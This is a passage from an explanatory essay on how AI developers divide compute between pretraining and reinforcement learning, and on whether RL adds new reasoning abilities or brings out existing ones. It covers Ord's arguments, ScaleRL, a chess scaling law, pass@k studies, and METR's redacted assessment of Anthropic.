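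Rollouts, like answers to users, take less compute when the model is small, so heavy RL gives a developer another reason to choose a smaller model and pretrain it for longer. Pope's lecture suggests that models may therefore be 100 times "over-trained" compared with the Chinchilla rule. Under that rule, from a 2022 DeepMind study, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of pretraining compute. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times that ratio. At 100 times the ratio, a model with 37 billion active parameters would need 74 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough because the rule comes from models that use all of their parameters for every token. Still, it shows that more RL can lead a developer to use more pretraining data, so the two stages do not only compete.

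One outside estimate, quoted by Transformer in 2025, is that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to serving. If the remaining 56% was research, and final runs took 9.6% of it as in 2024, those runs used about 5% of all the company's compute. Serving would then have used about eight times as much compute as the final runs of pretraining and RL combined. The figures come from different years and mix chips with money, but those differences can't explain such a large gap. An equal split among pretraining, RL and serving could describe OpenAI only if pretraining and RL each include their experiments, and even then they would get about 28% each, against 44% for serving.

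Pope has a stake in how people think about this because his company designs AI chips, and Dwarkesh Patel is an investor in the company. The assumptions matter more than that stake. They make equal spending a reasonable starting guess for a large developer with many users, but it isn't an estimate of what any particular company does.

### What closed laboratories have not disclosed

Anthropic has shown the data to outsiders but has not published them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up research at the company. According to thezvi's account of the report, METR had access to historical data on pretraining and RL, training compute in many domains, and about 15 employees for interviews. It submitted a report of about 100 pages.

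The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's own conclusions depended on it, but some of those descriptions were hard to write without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

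Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold methods, but it applies less clearly to one ratio between two amounts of compute, because a competitor would learn from it how Anthropic divides its chips but not what it does with them.

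The published findings offer only indirect evidence about compute. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. But Anthropic could have moved chips from pretraining to RL, or the other way round, without changing how fast its total training compute grew, so this finding doesn't show how compute was split between them.

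Outsiders can only guess how much training compute goes to RL. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited in *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, speculates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP and that pretraining accounted for much of its improvement. If most of that compute was pretraining, matching it would have taken roughly a thousand times the RL compute that Epoch AI estimated for R1. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research and has given the details only to external reviewers.

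OpenAI has disclosed more about its base models than about its RL. Its perplexity figures measure how well the base models predict code, but not how many operations went into training them. The most informative public figure for RL is still the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3, which dates from April 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He also said that companies were rushing to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI interprets hundreds of millions of dollars as more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A disclosure would need to show whether the companies raised their spending that far.

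DeepSeek's table of GPU-hours is close to the format needed to calculate RL's share of training. A developer would need to report chip-hours, to show each stage's share of investment, and the number of operations, to show its share of computation. These figures would need to cover pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and RL, with separate figures within RL for generating, grading and learning from rollouts. The developer would also need to say whether the figures include discarded rollouts and abandoned runs, which earlier model supplied any generated data, and how many released models share the same base model.

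A developer that considers the totals too sensitive could publish only the ratios, or let an evaluator such as METR confirm them. The law may also affect when Anthropic can publish. The company is in the quiet period after its stock market listing, which lasts until 14 December 2026 according to thezvi, and any new technical figure could lead people to ask why the company left it out of its prospectus.

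## Whether more reinforcement learning keeps paying

Whatever share of compute RL gets today, a developer who is thinking of raising it needs to know what the extra compute would buy. One approach is to ask how much a model can learn from a single example. Suppose the correct answer to a question is one token long and the model gives that token a probability of $p$. In next-token training the model receives the answer itself, and the information in it is its surprisal, the same quantity that sets the length of a compressed text. In RL the model guesses and receives only a pass or a fail. On average, that result can carry no more information than the binary entropy of $p$:

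$$I_{\text{label}} = -\log_2 p, \qquad I_{\text{reward}} \le -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/100,000. The correct token then provides 16.6 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail result on the model's guess provides only about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost certain to be wrong.

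| Probability of the correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

If the model's probabilities are accurate, seeing the answer is on average at least as informative as the reward, even when $p$ is above one half. At $p$ = 0.9, the formulas give 0.15 bits for the answer and up to 0.47 for the reward, which seems to favour RL, but the 0.15 bits applies only when the likely answer turns out to be right. One time in ten, another answer is right, and seeing it provides at least 3.3 bits. Averaged over both cases, seeing the answer provides at least 0.47 bits.

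RL needs a capable base model because it learns very little when successes are rare. At a success rate of 1/100,000, only about one in 6,000 groups of 16 rollouts contains a success, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. The reward carries more than a tenth of a bit only once the success rate exceeds about 1.3%. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes a similar amount of compute, as the power laws of pretraining suggest, RL would learn almost nothing for most of the climb from 1/100,000 to 1/2. Next-token prediction raises the success rate over that range with far less compute.

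### What a count of bits leaves out

Developers can keep the success rate in the useful range with a curriculum, which gives the model harder tasks as it improves. Self-play in games does this automatically, since a player who faces an equal opponent wins about half the time. Developers can also make rewards denser by giving partial credit or scoring each step of a solution. But a curriculum can't raise a pass-or-fail reward above one bit per rollout, and partial credit works only where someone can define it sensibly.

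A stronger reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Each digit of a stranger's phone number carries more than three bits but teaches a model nothing useful, whereas success or failure at a task is always relevant to that task. A model's own attempts also record how it noticed and corrected mistakes, a process that human text rarely records.

DeepSeek's figures show that the number of bits in a training signal is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will change. Each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it at most one bit about whether its answer was correct, for a total of at most about 660 kilobytes. Even at one bit per token, DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text carried nearly three million times as much. Yet the feedback from those attempts helped raise R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold.

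### Ord's argument from information

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) adds rollout length to this comparison. He starts from an upper limit of about 16 bits per token in pretraining, which falls to 11 once the model knows how common each token is. For most of pretraining, he estimates about 3 bits. He checks this estimate against GPT-4, assuming it has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That leaves room for about 3 bits per token.

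An RL rollout yields at most one bit of information, however long it is. Ord estimates that a typical rollout at the time of o1 was 10,000 tokens long, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, he guesses that a model writes about a million tokens. RL would then provide on the order of a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. OpenAI's recent scores of about 1.1 bits per token suggest that the 3 bits per token assumed for pretraining is too high for today's models, at least on code, but correcting this would shrink the gap between pretraining and RL by less than a factor of three.

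Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn far less in either kind of training. He adds that partial credit could raise the limit for RL and that some information is more valuable than the rest. His best guess for why RL has still worked so well is that it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually hindered learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on RL.

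Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of this hypothesis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, with RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a reasoning task not included in the training, Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% while Gemma's fell. RL on one subject can thus help with others, but not reliably, and the result depends partly on what the base model learned beforehand.

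### Ord's exchange rates

Ord's second argument, also from October 2025, relies on measured results from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. They show the model's accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and the other against the compute used to answer. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord reads both as logarithmic and as covering about a hundredfold range. Across that range, more RL raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while more compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so Ord concludes that 10,000 times as much RL compute gives the same improvement as 100 times as much compute for answering.

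OpenAI's chart for o3, which covers a 10,000-fold increase in RL, fits this rule. GPT-5 also matches o3 on two benchmarks with about a third of the tokens, as Ord would expect from another tenfold increase. OpenAI has not said how much RL GPT-5 received, so the GPT-5 result is consistent with the rule but does not confirm it.

To bring in pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates, one of them from Epoch AI, that 100 times as much pretraining is worth about 1,000 times as much compute for answering. If $m$ is the factor by which a developer scales up each kind of compute for the same gain, then

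$$m_{\text{answer}} = m_{\text{pre}}^{1.5}, \qquad m_{\text{RL}} = m_{\text{answer}}^{2} = m_{\text{pre}}^{3}$$

A step between GPT generations took about 100 times the pretraining compute, so RL would have to grow a millionfold to match it.

RL has been a bargain despite this because it started from so little. If RL uses a fraction $s$ of pretraining compute and a developer multiplies it by $m$, the total grows by a factor of

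$$\frac{1 + ms}{1 + s}$$

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute raises total training compute by 9% if RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, and by 82% if it starts at 10%. If RL and pretraining use equal compute, as xAI claimed for Grok 4, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimates that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling total training compute. Starting from equal amounts, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000, which is infeasible.

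The calculation is sound, but the exponent of 3 is fragile because it is the product of two rough estimates. If those estimates were 1.25 and 1.6 instead of 1.5 and 2, a GPT generation would take 10,000 times as much RL instead of a million. The RL curves also come from only one company and one mathematics competition.

### Objections to the exchange rates

One commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that his exchange rates apply only while both curves are rising. More time to answer eventually stops helping a given model, and RL can raise the level at which that happens. The commenter asked whether a version of Grok 4 with only pretraining could match the finished model if it had 100 times as much compute for answering. Ord does not claim that it could, since he accepts that RL made long reasoning productive. His rates therefore don't apply to problems that the weaker model would never solve,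 however long it worked.

Another commenter found a gap between Ord's two arguments. If RL were less efficient than pretraining by a constant factor, even a factor of a million, its curve would move to the right on a logarithmic chart but would be just as steep. A shallower curve requires something that gets worse as training goes on. Rollout length does, because R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to $s^k$ after $s$ steps, then the compute for $S$ steps is

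$$C \propto \int_0^S s^k\, ds \propto S^{k+1}$$

With $k$ = 1, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises only half as fast with the logarithm of compute. Ord agreed that this could account for part of the effect.

If this explanation is right, developers could improve the returns by keeping rollouts short. The same commenter expects more and better tasks to help too, because early on it was cheaper to add compute than to add tasks. He guesses an overall exponent of 1.5 to 2, which means RL would have to grow 1,000 to 10,000 times to match a GPT generation. That is still expensive, but far less so than growing a million times.

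A third objection is that the most valuable skills may be ones that ordinary text can't teach. In that case, a developer might devote 70% of its compute to RL, even if the best plan for abilities a model can acquire either way gives RL only 5%. Developers may also run out of good text before they run out of tasks for RL.

Ord's main claim is that growing compute will contribute less to progress, although he told one critic that he also expected progress itself to slow. METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up since October 2025, which is evidence against a general slowdown, though from only one company. But METR does not attribute this to faster growth in compute, so Ord's claim about compute could still be right.

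### ScaleRL

Outsiders can study curves of this kind properly only if someone publishes the numbers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did so after spending more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They set aside 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000 in mathematics and measured the model's accuracy on them every 100 steps, averaging over 16 attempts per problem. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

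$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the accuracy before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. A larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. Suppose accuracy starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 1. Accuracy is then 45% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 4,000, 54% after 8,000 and about 57% after 16,000, so each doubling adds less than the one before.

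Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run accurately predicted the second half. Three shorter runs with identical settings gave ceilings within about two percentage points of one another, so smaller differences between ceilings may be due to chance.

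The researchers then asked which choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it sooner.

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| A different RL loss (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | Faster |
| More precise arithmetic in the output layer | From 52% to 61% | No clear gain |
| Longer rollouts (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
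| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Writing new rollouts while training continues | About the same | Much faster |
| How the trainer scales advantages | About the same | About the same |
| More rollouts per task, with fewer tasks | About the same | About the same |

Longer rollouts and larger batches looked worse early in training and better later, so a developer who compared only short runs would have rejected both. Some of the other effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, including the one with the older loss. With the rest of the recipe in place, more precise arithmetic also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger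 one. Khatri and colleagues list the curriculum among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in their test the ceiling rose when they dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

For a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, more RL raises accuracy until it nears a ceiling, which a developer can estimate partway through training. Compared with Ord's argument, this is less pessimistic about the early part of the curve and more pessimistic about the end. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, while an S-curve means that the gain eventually shrinks to almost nothing. To improve further, the developer then has to change something else, such as the size of the model, the length of its rollouts or the supply of tasks.

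### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues did not vary pretraining systematically, so their curves can't show how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes chess experiments designed to answer that question. Chess makes it practical to study because small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. The models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and write each move as four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check.

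The researchers collected 54 billion tokens of human chess games from the website Lichess and trained models on varying amounts of this data with the next-token loss. They then fine-tuned the models to reason by writing out several possible continuations of a game before choosing one. The reasoning examples contain only chess moves. In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles with a single correct line of play and earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right. The main comparison covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

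From the results, the researchers derived a law that predicts the share of medium-hard puzzles a model solves on one attempt:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{10^{20}}$$

$L$ is the loss after pretraining, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute in FLOP. The first term gives the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and the fitted version is approximately

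$$f(L) = 0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.85 L}$$

Lowering the pretraining loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the predicted score from 24% to 43% with the same amount of RL. The ranking of models by pretraining loss closely matched their ranking after RL, with a correlation in absolute value of 0.93 after light RL and 0.99 after heavy RL. In this setting, pretraining loss was a better guide to the final result when models received more RL, which supports Pachocki's reason for tracking it.

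The second term, $g$, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the logarithm of $T$ and, more weakly, with the logarithm of $N$. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens raises $g$ by about 1.7 percentage points. Better pretraining therefore raises both the starting point for RL and the gain from additional RL compute.

### The best split and how it shifts

A developer has found the best split when moving a little compute from one stage to the other would no longer help. At that point,

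$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{\text{gain from 1\% more RL}}{\text{gain from 1\% more pretraining}}$$

Pope's argument for an equal split of compute assumes that one percent more pretraining and one percent more RL bring equal gains, but in the chess law pretraining brings the larger gain. RL's best share of total compute is about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does. At those splits, one percent more pretraining brings about four times the gain of one percent more RL at the smaller budget and 2.6 times at the larger.

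RL's share rises because the loss approaches a floor, so extra pretraining helps less and less, while the law assumes that each tenfold increase in RL keeps adding the same amount. The measured runs show the same trend without the fitted law. For the smallest of the four models, RL's share in the best results at each budget rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, stopping pretraining early to leave more compute for RL did not help. Missing the best share by a few percentage points would make little difference.

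These are shares of operations. If chip time is the scarce resource, the same rule applies to shares of chip time. Because RL uses chips less efficiently, at 10% utilisation against 30% for pretraining in the earlier example, 28% of chip time would give it only about 11% of operations.

The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on the goal. When the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL brought smaller gains, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

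### Why the chess result does not set a budget for large models

The researchers tested the law by leaving out all the models of one size and predicting their results from the rest. The typical error was 1.3 percentage points for the smallest models but 4.8 for the largest, which are only 3.4 times the size of the next largest. DeepSeek-V3-Base activates 54 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and its pretraining used about 3,300 times the largest budget the researchers considered. Errors could be much larger at that scale. The law also has no upper limit for RL, so with enough compute it would predict that a model solves more than 100% of the puzzles.

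RL's best share of training probably rises faster for chess than for language, because pretraining on chess runs into diminishing returns sooner. In the chess experiments, training on ten times as much text removed about 79% of the loss that comes from having limited data, compared with about 48% for language by the Chinchilla study's estimates. Chess models also need no knowledge of the world, and real tasks seldom have one correct solution that a program can verify.

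A check on mathematics gives some evidence that the general pattern carries over. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model, saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and applied RL to each. Versions with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. But all 14 were the same size, so this check can't show how the best split changes with scale.

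### A straight line or an S-curve

In the chess law, RL's gains rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, while in ScaleRL they level off toward a ceiling. Both can be right over a limited range, because a short stretch in the middle of ScaleRL's S-curve is almost straight. To test which predicts better, Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of RL on Qwen3-14B-Base, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute.

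Which curve predicted better depended on the training tasks. The model's later scores stayed closer to the straight line when it trained on mathematics alone. When it also trained on programming, its average score levelled off as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line overestimated it. Both curves predicted mathematics better than programming or planning. If forecasts already diverge within one doubling of compute, the result of extrapolating to a thousand times more compute depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chose.

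### The supply of tasks

Even if the curve is favourable, developers need a steady supply of harder tasks, because a model learns nothing more from a task it always solves. Harder tasks usually need longer rollouts, which provide less information per token. At the rate Xiaomi uses tasks, SWE-rebench's 21,336 programming tasks would last less than 14 steps before any had to be repeated. Repeating tasks can help, since the ScaleRL run kept improving while it went through the same mathematics problems several times, but developers still have to replace problems that the model has mastered.

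Tasks must also be easy to repeat, because models seem to need far more examples than people do. Dwarkesh Patel accepts an estimate of about a million times as many in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Copying websites and office software for training now takes a lot of human labour, but he expects that models will eventually program well enough to build the copies themselves. Rebuilding a complex application would also be a good RL task, so models that program better could create more tasks for training their successors.

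This would not help with work that nobody can rerun, such as winning a court case, so developers would still need skills to carry over from other tasks. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that a model may get worse when it has to handle longer texts than it was trained on, which Patel takes as a hint that skills may not carry over far. He reasons that if training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones of the same kind, it may not prepare it to run a business either. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. The remark is also about the length of the text, and a model could fail on long texts for technical reasons unrelated to its skill at planning.

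### Measurements that are still missing

A developer could get better evidence by applying one RL recipe to several large base models with known pretraining losses and training until the curves clearly bend. To test the fitted curve, it should publish its forecast before the second half of each run. It should also leave the largest model out of the fit, because the chess law did worst on the largest model.

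Such a study would have to score the models at a fixed answer length, so that longer reasoning is not mistaken for better training, and on subjects that the RL tasks did not cover. It should also vary the number of tasks while holding compute constant. If the ceiling rose with the number of tasks, developers would have reason to spend more on environments. If it rose mainly as the pretraining loss fell, developers would need better pretraining to get more out of RL. If neither made much difference, and each tenfold increase in RL improved scores only slightly at a fixed answer length, Ord would be right that the gains from scaling up RL are nearly exhausted.

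The largest developers probably have much of this evidence already, since they plot training curves for their own use and show some of them at product launches. If OpenAI had put numbers on the compute axis of its o1 chart, readers could see how much RL compute it took to go from 33% to 66% on AIME, and how much the next tenfold increase would have required.

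## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A rise from 33% to 66% on AIME could mean that RL taught a model to solve new problems, or that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. To tell these apart, and to test Pachocki's claim that RL mainly elicits what pretraining created, researchers usually let the base model try each problem many times. They then check whether the RL-trained model can solve problems that the base model would not solve in any feasible number of attempts.

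### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in a million attempts has only a 0.01% chance in 100 attempts, and would need a million attempts to reach 63%.

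A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts, averaged over all its problems, and the ranking of two models can change as $k$ grows. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RL, the model always solves the first and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 5%. The trained model's score stays at 50% with more attempts, while the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts and reaches 99% at 100. RL has made the model far more useful, even though it can no longer solve the second problem.

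### Where base models overtake

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) reported this pattern in real models. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared published RL-trained models with their starting points, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

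The RL-trained models were ahead at small $k$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed, but it missed four that the starting model solved.

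Yue and colleagues also ran their own RL on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH mathematics collection. The table shows the percentages of problems solved as training went on.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
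| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, the gap between the base and RL-trained models on new problems at 256 attempts was less than one point, or about seven of the 821 problems. Three of the six RL algorithms tested ended marginally above the base model on this measure. These results don't support the claim that base models consistently win when given many attempts. A clearer loss appeared later in training, as the model repeated the same 2,000 problems. At 128 problems per step, it had seen each one about 29 times by step 450. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but only 3 on new ones.

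Part of the decline occurs because RL makes a model's answers more alike, so extra attempts add less. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning had a different effect. A Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can add new patterns of reasoning, while current RL does not. However, R1 had acquired its long reasoning largely through RL, on a far bigger base model. The comparison shows what a small model can learn from R1, but not whether RL gave R1 those abilities or brought them out of its base model.

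### Lucky guesses

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Pass@1,024 on AIME is therefore poor evidence of reasoning unless somebody reads the solutions.

Yue and colleagues looked at problems that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts and checked whether at least one of the correct answers had sound reasoning. On GSM8K, the base model had a sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed the problems that were easiest to guess, the base model had one for five of six clear cases and the trained model for four of six. The base model can evidently solve some problems through sound reasoning even when it rarely succeeds,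 but a difference of one AIME problem can't establish which model can solve more problems.

Programming provides better evidence because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests, and the curves crossed there too. The possibility of lucky guesses therefore weakens the AIME result in particular, but it is not enough to dismiss the overall pattern.

### Longer training and longer chains

A month later, NVIDIA researchers replied with *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, arguing that earlier RL runs had stopped too early and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, with a KL penalty against a reference model that they periodically replaced. They reported gains even on problems where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model had already been trained on R1's reasoning, so the result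 concerns what RL can add to a distilled model rather than to a purely pretrained one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that every rollout fails on the problems that most require new reasoning, an obstacle that longer training alone does not remove. A curriculum could help by first teaching the model easier problems that share some of the same steps.

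The arithmetic behind this idea is simple. If a problem takes $M$ steps and the model gets each one right independently, its chance of solving the whole problem is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_M$$

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves it 17% of the time. Practice on single steps can therefore make a long problem solvable even if the model never trains on one.

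One study used invented systems of symbols so that no model could have memorized the answers. In one system, three letters represent the rotors of a cipher machine, and combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models received 100 steps of RL on single operations, then attempted chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a model had never solved in 128 attempts before RL, 22.6% were solved at least one time in eight afterward. The average success rate on those chains was 60%.

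But 128 failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. At the usual 95% confidence level, its success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. In Wang and colleagues' own five-step example, the model described as incapable would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their mechanism is more convincing for longer chains. At 20 steps, a base model that gets each step right 30% of the time would complete the solution only once in 29 billion attempts, too rarely for any feasible amount of sampling to find it. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% would bring the overall success rate to 36%.

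The same training improved Llama and Gemma models most on operations they had been bad at, but made them worse at some they had already mastered. The average reward can rise despite such losses, which is one way a trained model could end up solving fewer problems at large $k$.

### Models whose training data is known

Nobody outside the developers knows what text Qwen or Llama was pretrained on, so a surprising ability may come from pretraining text that nobody has identified. In two studies, researchers avoided this problem by building the pretraining data themselves.

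Tsilivis and colleagues extended their earlier toy task of multiplying +1s and −1s to multiplying two five-digit numbers. A quarter of the training examples included the full working and the rest only the answer. After next-token training, the model's most probable answer was almost never right. RL then raised that answer's accuracy to nearly 100%. Sampling suggests that the model could already multiply before RL, although the change in its most probable answer makes the ability look new. In runs where the model had learned from the worked examples, it wrote out the working about a quarter of the time and then got the answer right. At that rate, it would have a 94% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts.

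RL needed an existing ability to amplify. When the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the examples showed working, next-token training failed to teach the model the procedure in any of three runs, and RL could not make up for this. In the simpler task, RL also failed when it began too early in pretraining.

In the toy task, RL could make even a very rare worked solution common. Each round doubles the solution's odds, so 19 rounds would take its share from one in a million past the one-third threshold. The difficulty is in the first round, when the model would have to write about a million answers to produce even one worked solution.

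Tsilivis and colleagues saw both kinds of improvement in a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K examples, only 5% of which included the working, then applied RL. The model soon matched one fine-tuned with all the working included, then surpassed it. By the end, its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its pretraining data, which they could not check.

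*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* describes a stricter experiment. Zhang, Neubig and Yue generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams that specify which quantity depends on which. This let them set the number of operations in each problem and check every step of a solution, so a correct answer reached through wrong steps did not count. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL on problems at one of several difficulty levels.

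| Test problems | Base model before RL | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 operations | Solves nearly all of them within 128 attempts | Better on one attempt, no gain at 128 |
| 11 to 14 operations | Solves some within 128 attempts | Higher pass@128 after RL on problems of this length |
| 15 to 20 operations | Solves almost none within 128 attempts | Higher pass@128 after RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations |

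The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 percentage points. RL worked best on problems slightly beyond what pretraining had covered, and helped less when its training problems were much easier or much harder. This may explain the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which is common in the pretraining text of modern models. If a base model can already solve nearly every problem in 256 attempts, as Qwen2.5-7B can on MATH500, RL can raise its pass@256 only slightly.

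A second experiment tested how much exposure to a setting a model needs in pretraining before RL can extend its skills there. In pretraining, the models learned problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but saw only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Half of the later RL used the second setting. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining examples, RL failed to carry the model's skill over to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations and raised pass@128 by up to 60 points.

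RL could teach these models to combine known operations into chains longer than any in the pretraining text, and to extend a skill to a setting that the text barely covered. It could not make up for a setting that was missing from the text altogether. The chains with 15 to 20 operations are the strongest evidence of new ability in any of these studies, because the researchers know that the pretraining text contained none and they checked each step. However, the models are tiny, and 128 attempts is again a low limit.

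### Changes in the weights and outputs

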